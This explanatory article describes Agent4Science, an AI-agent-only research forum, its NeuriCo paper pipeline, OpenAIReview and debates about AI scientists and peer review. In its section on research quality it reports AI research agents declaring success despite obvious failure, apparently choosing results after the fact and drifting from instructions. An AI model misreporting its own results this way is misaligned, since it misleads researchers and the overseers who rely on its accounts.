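# Agent4Science: a social network where only AI agents discuss research

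## What is Agent4Science?

Agent4Science is a website where AI programs called agents post, review and debate research papers. People can read the discussions but cannot post. Chenhao Tan, an associate professor of computer science and data science at the University of Chicago, created it with a team at the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which Tan directs. The site works much like Reddit, a discussion site where users join topic groups, post links or text, and reply to one another in threads.

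Agent4Science has subgroups for research areas, including AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing harm), prompt engineering (how to word instructions to an AI model) and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). AI also wrote the papers posted there. Most come from NeuriCo, the same lab's program for designing experiments, running them and writing up the results, according to Claw Times, an online news site that retold a report on the forum from the journal *Nature*. Agents then discuss the papers in threads. Each agent has a descriptor such as "skeptic", "academic" or "storyteller", and replies have labels such as "supports", "probes" and "challenges", so readers can quickly see who agrees and who objects.

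In one thread that Tan highlighted for *Nature*, agents argued over how to use prompt engineering to reduce harmful medical misinformation in AI models' output. The exchange gave Tan angles that reading a paper alone would not have. Because this is a single thread chosen by the site's creator, it is better evidence of what the agents discuss than of how good their discussions usually are.

The lab had already built OpenAIReview, a tool that gives users an AI reviewer's feedback on papers they upload. Agent4Science lets many agents discuss the same paper with each other. The UChicago Data Science Institute, which announced the site, says most AI research tools work in isolation, running experiments, producing output and moving on. The lab's earlier work had shown, in the institute's words, that AI scientists working alone "can surface promising research directions". Agent4Science is meant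 to test whether they do better when they interact.

### Agents, scientists, preprints and reviews

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. With further training, it can follow instructions to answer questions, write code or draft a paper.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching, running code or posting a comment. The model picks a step, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step. John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, an article about a similar forum at Harvard, describes agents as goal-driven programs "that can act autonomously". Autonomously here means that nobody has to approve each step, though someone still has to start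 the program and give it a task.

An AI scientist is an agent, or a system of several agents, that carries a research project from idea to written paper. One example is the Chicago Human+AI Lab's *NeuriCo*, whose users can supply as little as a title, a field and a hypothesis and leave the rest to agents. On its home page, the lab calls Agent4Science "a social network for AI Scientists". This stretches the term a little, because an agent can take part just by commenting on other agents' papers, without doing any research itself.

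In scientific publishing, a preprint is a paper that its authors make public before formal review. Peer review is the assessment of a paper by others in its field, usually for a journal or conference that then decides whether to publish it. The Data Science Institute says that agents on the forum write "detailed peer reviews", but the paper is already on the site when the reviews arrive, so they are closer to public comments on a preprint than to reviews that help a journal decide what to publish.

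### How large it is

The only usage figures in circulation come from an April 2026 *Nature* report on the site. According to Claw Times's account of that report, the forum had by then roughly 40,000 comments from more than 150 agents. The Slop, a self-described AI newsroom, gives the same numbers, but it also took them from *Nature*, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These figures give an average of about 270 comments per agent, though the true average is probably somewhat lower because 150 is the minimum number of agents. Activity may also be uneven, with a few dozen agents writing most of the comments. Claw Times lists Agent4Science among the platforms launched in 2026, so the comments accumulated within four months at most. That is roughly two comments a day per agent, or more if the site opened after January or many agents joined late.

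Writing two considered comments a day on other people's papers would be a heavy commitment for a human researcher, but it takes an agent almost no effort. This is the main reason why the volume of discussion is a poor measure of its worth. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who helped to build another forum for agents, told *Nature* that talk "is especially cheap for these AI agents". When a busy scientist spends an hour criticising a paper, that hour is weak evidence that the scientist thought the paper worth criticising. An agent gives up nothing comparable when it replies, so a long thread need not mean that any person or agent found the paper important.

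Tan (2025) made a related argument before the forum existed, in an October essay titled *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*. Tan wrote of AI-generated research ideas that "quantity does not equal quality", and held that they become useful only once people select and evaluate them. On this view, science is short of human attention, and scientists might never notice real breakthroughs even if millions of AI-written papers contained them. The argument largely applies to comments too. Reading the 40,000 comments at one minute each would take about 670 hours, or nearly seventeen 40-hour weeks.

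A better measure would count the results of comments, such as an error that an agent found and an author then corrected, a new experiment that settled a dispute, or a human researcher who changed course after reading a thread. The April figures include none of these. They show little more than that the software works and that agents use it heavily.

Many of the 150 agents seem likely to run on the same few language models, since few companies make the leading ones. If so, their opinions are not as independent as those of 150 researchers would be. A "skeptic" and an "academic" may be the same model with different instructions, so agreement among ten agents about a paper could mean much less than ten separate judgements.

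The forum's focus on AI is probably due to NeuriCo, which produced most of the papers. The research ideas that the lab has put through NeuriCo so far are mainly about machine learning. Machine learning experiments also suit an AI scientist because they can run entirely on a computer, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory and someone to work in it. Any findings from the forum about discussion among agents will therefore apply first to one rather special field.

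### What "no humans" means

People can read everything on the Agent4Science forum, but they cannot submit a comment, a review or a paper under their own names. The headline of *Nature*'s report on it began "No humans allowed", which accurately describes who may post.

People do, however, create the agents. A person who wants to take part sets up an agent, chooses the topics it follows, and gives it a persona, which is the character, interests and way of arguing set by its instructions. The agent also needs a runtime, the software that keeps it running and connects it to a site. The lab offers an open-source runtime called Flamebird. People also contribute to the papers, since NeuriCo works from research ideas proposed by humans as well as by AI.

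Humans therefore have considerable influence on the forum, but they exert it before the conversation starts. For example, a researcher who sets up a skeptical agent with an interest in prompt engineering has already settled which threads the agent will tend to enter and what sort of thing it will tend to say. The researcher does not control the agent's exact words or whether any particular reply is sensible.

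Some descriptions of the site understate human involvement, and others overstate it. The Slop writes that the agents discuss, debate and review "all without human input", but the same article explains that humans configure the agents and set their parameters. The Data Science Institute says that the platform has "human oversight at its center", with people directing the agents and keeping the platform in line with human priorities and values. That seems generous. People can control an agent by choosing its character in advance and monitor it by reading its posts afterwards, but this is fairly thin oversight unless somebody regularly acts on what they read. In April 2026 Tan told *Nature* that the team planned to bring in more human input and to find ways of bringing insightful discussions to researchers' attention. The first plan suggests that the team did not think the existing human input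 was sufficient.

### Three similar names

Two other projects have almost the same name as the forum, and figures or findings about one can easily end up attached to another.

The oldest is Agents4Science (with an extra "s"), a conference that researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised in October 2025. It shares only a theme with the Chicago lab's website. The organisers describe it in Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* as the first venue to require AI authorship. Almost all journals and conferences forbid naming an AI as a co-author, which the organisers argued gives researchers a reason to hide how much an AI contributed. Their rules, in Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*, required the AI to be the primary contributor, comparable to the sole first author of a conventional paper. The AI had to do the coding, figures and writing.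 Humans could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, and had to document what they did.

AI also served as the main reviewer at the conference, but *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, describes humans as "co-authors and co-reviewers". The conference had submissions and a date, while the Chicago site is a standing forum. Tan's essay of that same month mentions Agents4Science as an example of an AI-run venue that could reveal new ideas and ways of working, so the Chicago team knew of the conference before it gave its own site nearly the same name.

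The second project does belong to the Chicago lab. In November 2025, the lab started the Agent4Science Arena, a weekly competition in which people vote on research ideas and the lab has research agents carry out the chosen ones. Confusingly, the lab's home page calls this the "weekly Agents4Science competition", with the Stanford "s", a few lines above its entry for Agent4Science the social network. The main difference is that on the social network, agents also do the judging, at least initially.

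The forum came last, though its exact opening date is uncertain. UChicago CS, the university's computer science department, republished the Data Science Institute's announcement of it on April 6, 2026. The announcement likens the site to a "moltbook" for AI scientists, after Moltbook, a general forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

### Since April 2026

The project has not visibly closed. In mid-August 2026, the UChicago CS website still had the announcement, which invites collaborators to visit the forum or build agents with Flamebird. This is weak evidence that the project is still active, since universities seldom take down old news. The lab also lists the forum among its current projects, but the latest dated news item on that page is from February. The April figures appear to be the most recent published count of agents and comments, and it is unclear how busy the forum is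 in December 2026.

*NeuriCo*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 20 weeks of the weekly competition, in which the lab ran agents 180 times on more than 60 machine learning ideas. The agents did well at summarising earlier literature, assembling and filtering data, and statistical analysis, where they honestly reported results that showed no effect. Their failures were also consistent, and the lab traces them to one weakness: the agents "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality".

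None of those 180 runs took place on the forum, and the abstract gives no results for it. The finding still matters a good deal there, because NeuriCo supplies most of the papers that the forum's agents discuss. If NeuriCo's agents cannot tell a worthwhile study from a pointless one, the agents discussing the papers would have to notice. Those agents also run on language models and may well share the weakness. But it is often easier to spot a flaw in someone else's study than to avoid one in your own, and an agent told to look for flaws might catch what the agent that wrote the paper missed.

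## How does an idea become a paper and then a discussion?

The sample idea in the README, or introductory file, for *NeuriCo* shows how little a person needs to supply. The title is "Do LLMs understand causality?", the field is artificial intelligence, and the hypothesis is that large language models (LLMs) "can distinguish causal from correlational relationships". Two things are correlated if they tend to occur together. For example, ice cream sales and drownings are correlated, but ice cream doesn't cause drownings. Hot weather increases both.

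The three entries leave nearly everything open, including which models to test, what to ask them and what score would count as understanding. A supervisor would probably ask a student for more detail, but NeuriCo can start work straight away. The lab gives no results for the sample, so the experimental details that follow are illustrative.

### Where the ideas come from

A user can write an idea in a short file or take one from IdeaHub, a site where scientists rate and comment on research ideas and mark the ones that interest them. IdeaHub belongs to Hypogenic.ai, the platform that Tan launched with *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*. An assistant on the platform helps users develop an idea in conversation. They can then publish it on IdeaHub, share it within their organisation or keep it private.

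Nobody has to follow the ratings on IdeaHub. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan points out that scientists can choose ideas that have had little attention or seem counterintuitive, which fits Tan's wider view that people should do the selecting. In the lab's weekly competition, by contrast, votes decide which ideas the agents carry out. *EvoScientist* (2026), a paper on another AI research system, describes Hypogenic mainly in terms of this competition. Voters see an idea before anyone has tested it, so they probably favor an appealing question over a dull one that would be easier to answer well.

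Once a user has picked an idea, a single command downloads it, converts it to NeuriCo's format, creates a project folder on the code-sharing site GitHub, runs the research agent and produces a paper. Users can also specify background papers, datasets, methods and measures of success. For the causality idea, they might name the models to test and an existing set of questions.

### From hypothesis to paper

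NeuriCo runs a coding agent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, with Claude as the default, rather than a language model of its own. It gives the agent written instructions for each stage, with separate files for the search for resources, the research method, the experiment and the structure of the paper. Users can edit all of these files. The quality of a NeuriCo paper therefore depends heavily on which model the agent used, and a poor result from an old model may not apply to a new one.

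The agent first searches the literature. If the user has set up the right accounts, the agent can use paper-finder, a tool that searches the academic index Semantic Scholar and has a language model score the results for relevance. Otherwise it searches by itself. For the causality idea, it would look for earlier tests of causal reasoning in LLMs, to avoid repeating them and to borrow their questions.

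Next it needs data and baselines. A baseline is a simpler method or an earlier result that a new result should beat. Suppose the agent finds 500 short passages, half describing a cause and half only a correlation, and asks a model to tell them apart. Guessing would score about 50%, so 85% looks good. But a crude program that answers "causal" whenever it finds "because" or "leads to" might also score 85%. The experiment would then give no reason to think the model understands causes, and a researcher would discover this only by including the crude program.

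The agent then designs the experiment, writes the code for it and runs it. The lab recommends doing this in a container, a software environment with its own files and programs, kept apart from the rest of the user's computer. This limits the damage that mistakes in the agent's code can do, which is especially important because the lab's quick-start command includes a "full permissions" option, under which the agent never asks for approval. According to the skill file for *NeuriCo*, which tells coding agents how to operate the program, the container shares only three of the computer's folders: the settings, the instruction templates and the workspace for results. According to the README, the container also receives the user's login credentials for the AI model, so the isolation protects files better than it protects that account.

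After the experiment, the agent analyses the results, draws plots and writes the paper, by default in the format of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The write-up of a quick experiment therefore looks like a paper that took months. Readers often treat careful presentation as a rough sign of careful work, but here they can infer almost nothing from it.

NeuriCo also uploads the code and results to GitHub, publicly unless the user chooses otherwise. This is an advantage over many human-written papers, because anyone who doubts the 85% can look at the questions, check how the code marked the answers and rerun the experiment.

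### Synthetic data and the one-hour limit

When NeuriCo's agents cannot find suitable data or baselines, they create their own. They also always go on to run the experiment, so that the agent "doesn't get stuck", according to the README. These choices make the software easier to use, but they also affect how far a reader should trust the papers.

Synthetic data are generated by a program rather than collected from the world. They might even be the better choice for the causality idea. The ice cream example probably appears many times in a language model's training text, so a correct answer could come from memory. A new story about an invented fertiliser and an invented crop disease avoids that problem. But the same model may end up writing the questions, answering them and marking the answers. If it misrepresents causation, the same mistake could appear at all three stages, and the score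 would still look excellent.

Home-made baselines are more worrying. Almost any method looks good beside a weak baseline, and an agent that has to invent its own can easily make a weak one without meaning to mislead. Somebody else has at least tried to make a baseline from published work perform well.

The rule that agents always proceed also has a drawback. Researchers who read the literature often find that someone has already answered their question, or that no available data could answer it. They should then stop, and NeuriCo's process has no obvious step for this. A person can reject an idea beforehand or discard the paper afterwards, but between those points, the software will turn a poor idea into a paper about as readily as a good one.

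As of March 2026, the software also stopped execution after one hour unless the user set a different limit. That is enough time to put a few hundred questions to several existing models, but it leaves little time to notice an odd result, work out what might explain it and run a second experiment to check, which is often what makes a finding convincing. The limit could make synthetic data more common, since generating questions usually takes less time than finding and cleaning a real dataset.

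### How agents discuss the paper

Suppose the finished paper goes up on Agent4Science with its score of 85%. Agents respond to it with personas that people gave them, such as the "skeptic", "academic" and "storyteller" that Claw Times mentions.

In agents of this kind, a persona is usually a piece of text that the model receives along with whatever it has to answer. The skeptic's text might include an instruction to look for claims that go beyond the data, the academic's an instruction to make comparisons with earlier studies, and the storyteller's an instruction to write an account that a non-specialist could follow. These instructions change what the model looks for and how it writes, but they don't give it any new knowledge about causality. Researchers have tested separately whether personas also improve the model's judgement.

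A language model does nothing until software sends it text, so every agent on the forum also needs a runtime, such as the lab's Flamebird. In general, a forum runtime has to fetch new posts, decide when to call the model, send it the persona and the thread, publish the reply and repeat. The settings for these steps could shape a discussion as much as the personas do. An agent that checks the site every ten minutes will write far more than one that checks once a day, even if its comments are no better.

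Each reply has a label showing how it relates to the post it answers. Under the causality paper, a reply labelled "supports" might cite another study with a similar result. One labelled "probes" might ask whether the causal passages contained give-away words such as "because". One labelled "challenges" might argue that a program that only looks for keywords would score just as well, so the paper's conclusion does not follow.

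Counting these labels as votes would be misleading, because an agent whose creator told it to be skeptical will tend to challenge papers whether they are good or bad. Ten challenges may therefore reflect how the agents were set up more than the quality of the paper. The content of the replies is more informative, especially when a reply proposes a check that someone could run. For example, anyone with the project's files could settle the question about give-away words in a few minutes.

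### OpenAIReview

OpenAIReview, the lab's earlier tool, has a single AI reviewer list a paper's problems. In *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, Tan (2026) explains the need for AI reviewing with a feedback cycle that the researchers Bergstrom and Gross described. When too many papers arrive, overworked reviewers make less accurate decisions, so weak papers have a better chance of acceptance. This encourages authors to submit more of them, which adds to the reviewers' load. Tan and colleagues added AI writing tools to this model and found that once the effort of producing a paper falls below a certain point, nearly all authors submit regardless of quality. In their model, only more accurate reviewing can stop this, and Tan doubts that the supply of human reviewers can grow fast enough to provide it.

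OpenAIReview reads a paper from beginning to end and keeps a running summary of its main claims, definitions and equations. The summary lets it detect inconsistencies that a program checking each section separately would miss, such as a term whose meaning changes between page 3 and page 12.

To see how much the summary helps, Tan's team compared several versions of the tool with Refine, an existing reviewing service. Refine had made 52 comments on four papers, from genetics, information theory, economics and neuroscience, and a language model judged how many of these comments each version matched. All the versions used Claude Opus 4.5, which is now an old model.

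| Version of OpenAIReview | Comments on the four papers | Refine's comments matched by issue | Refine's comments matched by location | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt (zero-shot) | 23 | 0% | 23.1% | about $0.30 |
| Each section separately | 211 | 15.4% | 50.0% | about $1 |
| Running summary, short list | 68 | 25.0% | 69.2% | about $4 |
| Running summary, full list | 247 | 44.2% | 86.5% | about $4 |

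The running summary clearly helped, since even its short list matched more of Refine's comments than the section-by-section version did with three times as many comments. The UChicago Data Science Institute publicises the more flattering of the two measures, the best location figure, rounded to 87%. This measure counts a match when OpenAIReview commented on the same part of the paper as Refine, even if the comments were about different issues. The two tools raised the same issue in only 44% of cases (23 of 52). With about 62 comments per paper, the full list will also often land near Refine's comments by luck.

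A bigger gap is that the comparison doesn't show how many of the 247 comments were correct. Some comments that Refine didn't make may be real discoveries, and others may be false alarms that waste an author's time. Tan calls the dataset very small and says the lack of good ways to evaluate AI reviews is a significant problem in the field.

OpenAIReview also works only from a paper's text. It could detect a mismatch if the causality paper reported 85% in its abstract and 58% in a table, but it would not detect that the code had marked wrong answers as right, because the text would still be consistent. Tan wants AI reviewers to run code and check statistics, and the lab has done some early work on this. NeuriCo's papers would suit such checks, since their code is usually public.

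Tan is cautious about fully automating decisions to accept or reject papers, though the team is exploring how AI reviews could inform the people who make them. A bad rejection is harder to undo than a bad suggestion, which an author can ignore, and every paper has limitations that a reviewer could cite as grounds for rejection. The forum mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't accept or reject papers.

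### How good is the research?

The lab's weekly competition is the most direct evidence about the papers NeuriCo produces. It had 180 runs over 20 weeks, an average of nine a week and slightly fewer than three per idea. The 20 weeks probably ended around April 2026, so the results apply to models from that period.

The lab's abstract for *NeuriCo* lists among the agents' strengths that they reported honestly when an experiment found no effect. Earlier systems often did not. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to take four machine learning ideas all the way to a paper using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed, and the fourth appeared at the Agents4Science conference in 2025. One recurring problem was that the system tended to declare success despite obvious failure. If the causality experiment found that a model did no better than guessing, a NeuriCo agent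 would apparently be fairly likely to say so.

The agents' main weakness is their poor judgement of research quality. NeuriCo's design might explain part of it, because agents must always proceed, usually within an hour, and so have little opportunity to use any good judgement they may have. A study from August 2026 gave agents far more freedom and still found much the same weakness.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but could not see the original findings. The papers' authors then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would. The team calls this procedure a shadow evaluation.

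The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World. David Africa, one of them, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought that the agent had chosen its results after the fact. Nature's *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026), published three days after the study, similarly reports in its summary that the system developed concepts from two computer science papers but "the original authors were not impressed".

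*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* identified five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded unimaginatively when a design had shortcomings, and were bad at backing out of dead ends. They also kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. A second model running in different software failed in the same ways, so one badly built system probably wasn't the cause.

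Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which made them unusually expert but perhaps less open to a different approach. This might explain a middling score, but it is less likely to explain a 1 out of 6, since the criticisms included unsupported conclusions and nearly unreadable prose.

Another project had a result much more favourable to AI scientists. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and refined their methods.

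That success counts against the claim that agents can never judge research, but the task was different. The team had already chosen a problem worth solving, and an agent could probably tell from its results whether it was getting closer. With the causality idea, however, a model's score on the 500 passages can go up without showing whether the model understands causes, so the agent has to realise that the test itself is poor.

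Better models should improve the forum's papers, though by how much is unclear. Sakana AI reports that papers from its system, The AI Scientist, get better as the underlying models improve. However, an automated reviewer scored those papers, and the company still lists naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's limitations.

Automated scores of this kind need checking against human judgments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports one such check, in which people compared pieces of AI research on which two AI judges disagreed. They sided 63% of the time with the judge that scored work against a detailed list of criteria. This was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.109), so the study doesn't establish whether the detailed criteria brought the AI judge closer to human taste.

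## Why build a forum where only AI agents can post?

Human researchers make progress partly by sharing findings and catching each other's mistakes. The UChicago Data Science Institute presents Agent4Science as a way to give AI scientists the same advantage, so that they "can rapidly learn from each other" at a large scale.

Most AI scientists work alone. A NeuriCo agent testing the causality idea might discover that a crude keyword program scores as well as the language model. The next agent to study causal reasoning could use that result, but only if its literature search happens to find the first agent's paper. On a forum, the first agent could post the result in a thread that a hundred other agents read the same day.

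Agents that run on the same few models have less to teach each other than people do, which weakens the comparison with human science. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a scientist's blog post, says the argument that agents who socialise will become collectively intelligent because humans did "sounds hollow". This doubt applies less to experimental results, because no model has been trained on the outcome of a new experiment, and an agent that posts one gives every other agent new information. The case for the forum is therefore stronger for sharing findings than for exchanging opinions.

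According to Claw Times, Tan told *Nature* that the goal was to "imagine a different possibility of what knowledge production could look like", which is a looser aim than speeding up science. A forum could meet that aim without producing any important findings, by showing what agents do when they run a scholarly discussion themselves. It might also explain why people cannot post, though the institute gives no reason for the rule. If people joined the threads, it would be harder to tell whether the agents could have reached a good argument without them.

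### Sharing what scientists leave unpublished

A broader case for such forums is that agents could share what human scientists often don't. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments often go unreported and other laboratories repeat them. In *AI Scientists Need a Social Network*, William Bolton and Ben Williams compare the published record to the tip of an iceberg, and they want agents to post hypotheses, choices of method and intermediate results, including negative ones, as they work.

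Earlier attempts to build open platforms for scientists mostly failed, and Bolton and Williams blame incentives. Preparing work for others to use takes time, may help a rival and seldom wins a grant. Agents already keep their inputs, outputs and logs in digital form, so sharing them takes little effort.

That removes the time burden but not the rivalry. A laboratory that owns an agent may still not want competitors to see a promising half-finished result. Bolton and Williams suggest private access for commercial research, which would encourage companies to join but keep some of their most useful failures out of the shared record.

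Unlike Agent4Science, their proposal lets both humans and agents take part, because human researchers have practical knowledge and judgment that agents may lack. They also suggest measuring contributions by upvotes, responses and how far others build on them, and think these measures could replace peer review. Upvotes and responses seem a poor choice for agents, which can produce both with almost no effort. Measuring how far others build on a result is more promising, since an agent at least has to run an experiment to do so.

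### Tan's case against autonomous AI scientists

Six months before the university announced the forum, Tan published *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, which seems to count against building one. Tan and Haokun Liu followed it with a full paper in February 2026. *The Mirage* starts from the claim that science has no value in itself, because people decide which problems are important and what counts as a breakthrough, and their decisions reflect human needs and values.

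Tan then describes science as a problem of allocating resources, whereas leaders of AI companies tend to treat it as a problem of intelligence, which a clever enough machine would solve. Funders have limited money, scientists have limited time, and many hypotheses need a biology laboratory or a season of fieldwork to test. An AI that proposes a thousand hypotheses doesn't reduce the money or time needed to test each one. Somebody has to choose which to test, and Tan holds that the choice depends on personal goals, ethics and collective priorities.

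This doesn't show that people must make every choice. A charity could set the goal of treating a particular disease and let an AI pick which of a thousand molecules to test first. Tan accepts that AI may become effective at some of these choices, so the argument depends mainly on the next claim, that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its choices.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains why. An AI system cannot lose its job or professional licence, go to prison or compensate the people it harms. But the paper also warns against holding whoever takes the final step responsible for everything. The model's developer may know of a flaw that the user cannot see, and a person who approves results without examining them provides only an illusion of accountability. Tan's argument therefore works only if the accountable person understands what they are approving.

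*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) instead proposes that agents could serve as editors under explicit rules. They would have to record their reasons and face independent appeals, and they would keep their authority only while they performed well. The paper acknowledges that performance measures could reward conformity and that appeals could repeat the original bias. Still, if accountability is meant to correct mistakes, removing a bad agent editor may achieve much of that, but it is not enough if someone must also answer to the public for how its money was spent. Tan's claim is much more convincing for the second purpose than for the first.

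The essay concludes that scientists should concentrate on two roles. A selector decides where to put resources, and an evaluator gathers the information needed to decide well. For the causality idea, a selector would decide whether the question deserves an experiment and, after seeing the 85% score, whether to continue. An evaluator would ask whether the test measures understanding, check the code and compare the score with a keyword program's. Tan stresses that selection continues throughout a project, beyond the initial choice of topic.

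Others describe a similar shift. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if machine reasoning became abundant, the scarce resources would be worthwhile questions, contact with the physical world, validation and accountable authority. In the survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect humans to remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability.

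However, evaluation may be a less secure role for humans than selection. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* points out that AI can also generate critiques and plausible defences. Agent4Science is a clear example, since its agents mostly criticise papers.

### The production-progress paradox

Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, yet several studies suggest that progress has stayed level or slowed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this the production-progress paradox, and Tan's essay draws on it. The gap opened before AI writing tools were common, because universities and funders reward researchers for publishing a lot. AI could widen it by making papers easier to write without making them easier to check or understand.

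Tan argues that progress comes from deep comprehension, which extra papers don't supply. The essay compares automated research to taking a forklift to the gym. The forklift moves the weights, but nobody gets stronger. Tan would use the forklift to bring more weights to the gym, meaning AI should supply possibilities while people do the thinking. The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of AI-written science, also argues that the value of science is the human understanding it creates.

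Another possible explanation is that the easy discoveries came first, and each new one now takes more work and more papers. In that case, cheap research labour would be what science needs, and publishing less would make matters worse. The paradox alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two support nearly opposite policies.

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for signs of faster progress in papers and abstracts from the preprint site arXiv. The number of papers per year had grown fastest in artificial intelligence, where titles and abstracts had become more alike since November 2022. Papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer.

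These counts fit Tan's worry, but they are a crude test of it, because a theorem that settles an old problem counts the same as one that changes nothing. The data also cover only open academic work up to June 2026, so they would miss much of what AI companies do with their unreleased models.

### Does the site contradict the essay?

There is a good case that Agent4Science conflicts with Tan's view. Tan wanted people to select and evaluate, but on the forum agents review the papers and argue about their merits. NeuriCo supplies papers that nobody would otherwise have written, and each can attract hundreds of comments. Reviewers have no reputation to lose if they miss a paper's flaws. The essay concludes that "science without human judgment is not science at all", yet the forum's agents publish and debate papers with no human judgment in between.

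A more charitable view is that the forum produces material for people to judge. If an agent points out a missing baseline, a scientist can use the comment without letting the agent decide anything. According to the essay, AI should enlarge the range of possibilities that scientists choose from. Tan can also experiment with agent-only discussion without believing that science should work this way.

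Tan's public statements support the charitable view. Shortly before the forum was announced, Tan (2026) still expected scientists to become selectors and evaluators, as stated in the abstract for *Science in the Age of AI*, a talk on January 27, 2026. The university also calls the site a step toward collaboration between humans and AI.

The site's design fits the essay less well, because the human oversight the institute describes happens mostly before a discussion begins, while the essay insists that judgment should continue throughout the research. A scientist who notices mid-thread that all the agents have misunderstood an experiment cannot post a correction. Tan's April plan to add more human input would bring the site closer to the essay if people could redirect discussions as well as start them.

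The team's other plan, to bring insightful discussions to researchers' attention, raises a harder problem because someone has to decide which discussions are insightful. People would have to read many dull discussions to find them. Agents could do the filtering instead, but they would then take over part of the selector's role, even if a person made the final choice from their shortlist.

Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that automated signals shape what gets attention even under human oversight. Hullman is fairly comfortable with AI checking for plagiarism, invented citations or results that a paper's own code fails to reproduce. Using AI to rank papers by scientific value is riskier, because nobody has found reliable signs of good science. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at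 first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have counted against it. By the same reasoning, agents could fairly safely flag a thread where someone failed to reproduce a score, but a ranking of threads by insight would deserve much less trust.

The charitable view also assumes that agents widen the choice, and the evidence for this is discouraging. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked working scientists to take part in what they call the largest evaluation of its kind, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by James Evans and co-authors, who found that researchers using AI published more and advanced faster, while AI-aided research as a whole covered a smaller set of topics. These findings are associations, so they cannot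 show that AI caused the narrowing.

Neither result comes from a forum, and agents with different personas might explore more widely there than a single model does. Bolton and Williams hope to prevent groupthink by rewarding work on neglected areas. But if the agents' ideas still cluster, a scientist could have about the same ideas to choose from even after a thousand more comments.

### What more text costs

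A forum can contain many useful comments and still leave scientists worse off if those comments take too long to find. Suppose one comment in a hundred is useful. A scientist who reads a comment a minute will need about an hour and forty minutes to find each useful one. If half an hour with a colleague yields something equally useful, reading the forum is a bad use of time.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that automation makes research easier to produce, but doesn't make it easier to decide whether a question matters or an answer is reliable. Fluent but poorly supported papers can use up reviewers' time, computing budgets and access to instruments. This seems to be the most serious objection to the forum, because better agents wouldn't solve the problem. They would write more good comments, but someone would still have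 to find them.

Scientific publishing is already under this kind of pressure. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (June 2026), Jessica Hullman relayed reports that a leading language-technology conference received over 17,000 submissions in one cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. A machine learning journal that used to get 500 submissions in about 60 days was getting them in 19. According to *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, the preprint site arXiv blamed an "unmanageable influx" when it began taking computer science review articles only after a journal or conference had accepted them.

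The Chicago lab's model of the feedback cycle in peer review puts rough numbers on the danger. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, assume that authors submit a paper when the value of acceptance, multiplied by its probability, is at least the cost of submitting. Reviews become noisier when reviewers have too much to do:

σ²(S) = σ₀² × (1 + α × max(0, S/K − 1))

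Here S is the volume of submissions, K is the reviewers' capacity, σ₀² is the noise in reviews at a normal load, and α sets how quickly that noise grows under overload. The noise stays at σ₀² while S is below K, and every submission beyond K adds to it.

In the baseline case, with a submission cost of 0.20, 53% of potential authors submit, and accepted papers have an average quality of 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scenario meant to represent current trends, the cost falls to 0.08, capacity grows slightly and reviews get a little noisier. Nearly all potential authors then submit, and the average quality of accepted papers falls to 0.346. The average for all papers is 0.286, so the collapsed system still does somewhat better than picking papers at random.

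Roughly halving the basic noise can rescue the collapsed system, but doubling the reviewers' capacity does not. Liu and Tan chose the distribution of quality for illustration and didn't fit it to any real conference, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Ten agents commenting on every paper on Agent4Science would add a lot of reviewing capacity, but they would help readers choose what to read only if their comments separated good papers from bad ones more accurately than a quick look at the abstracts. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives reason to doubt that they would. It found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores they gave it.

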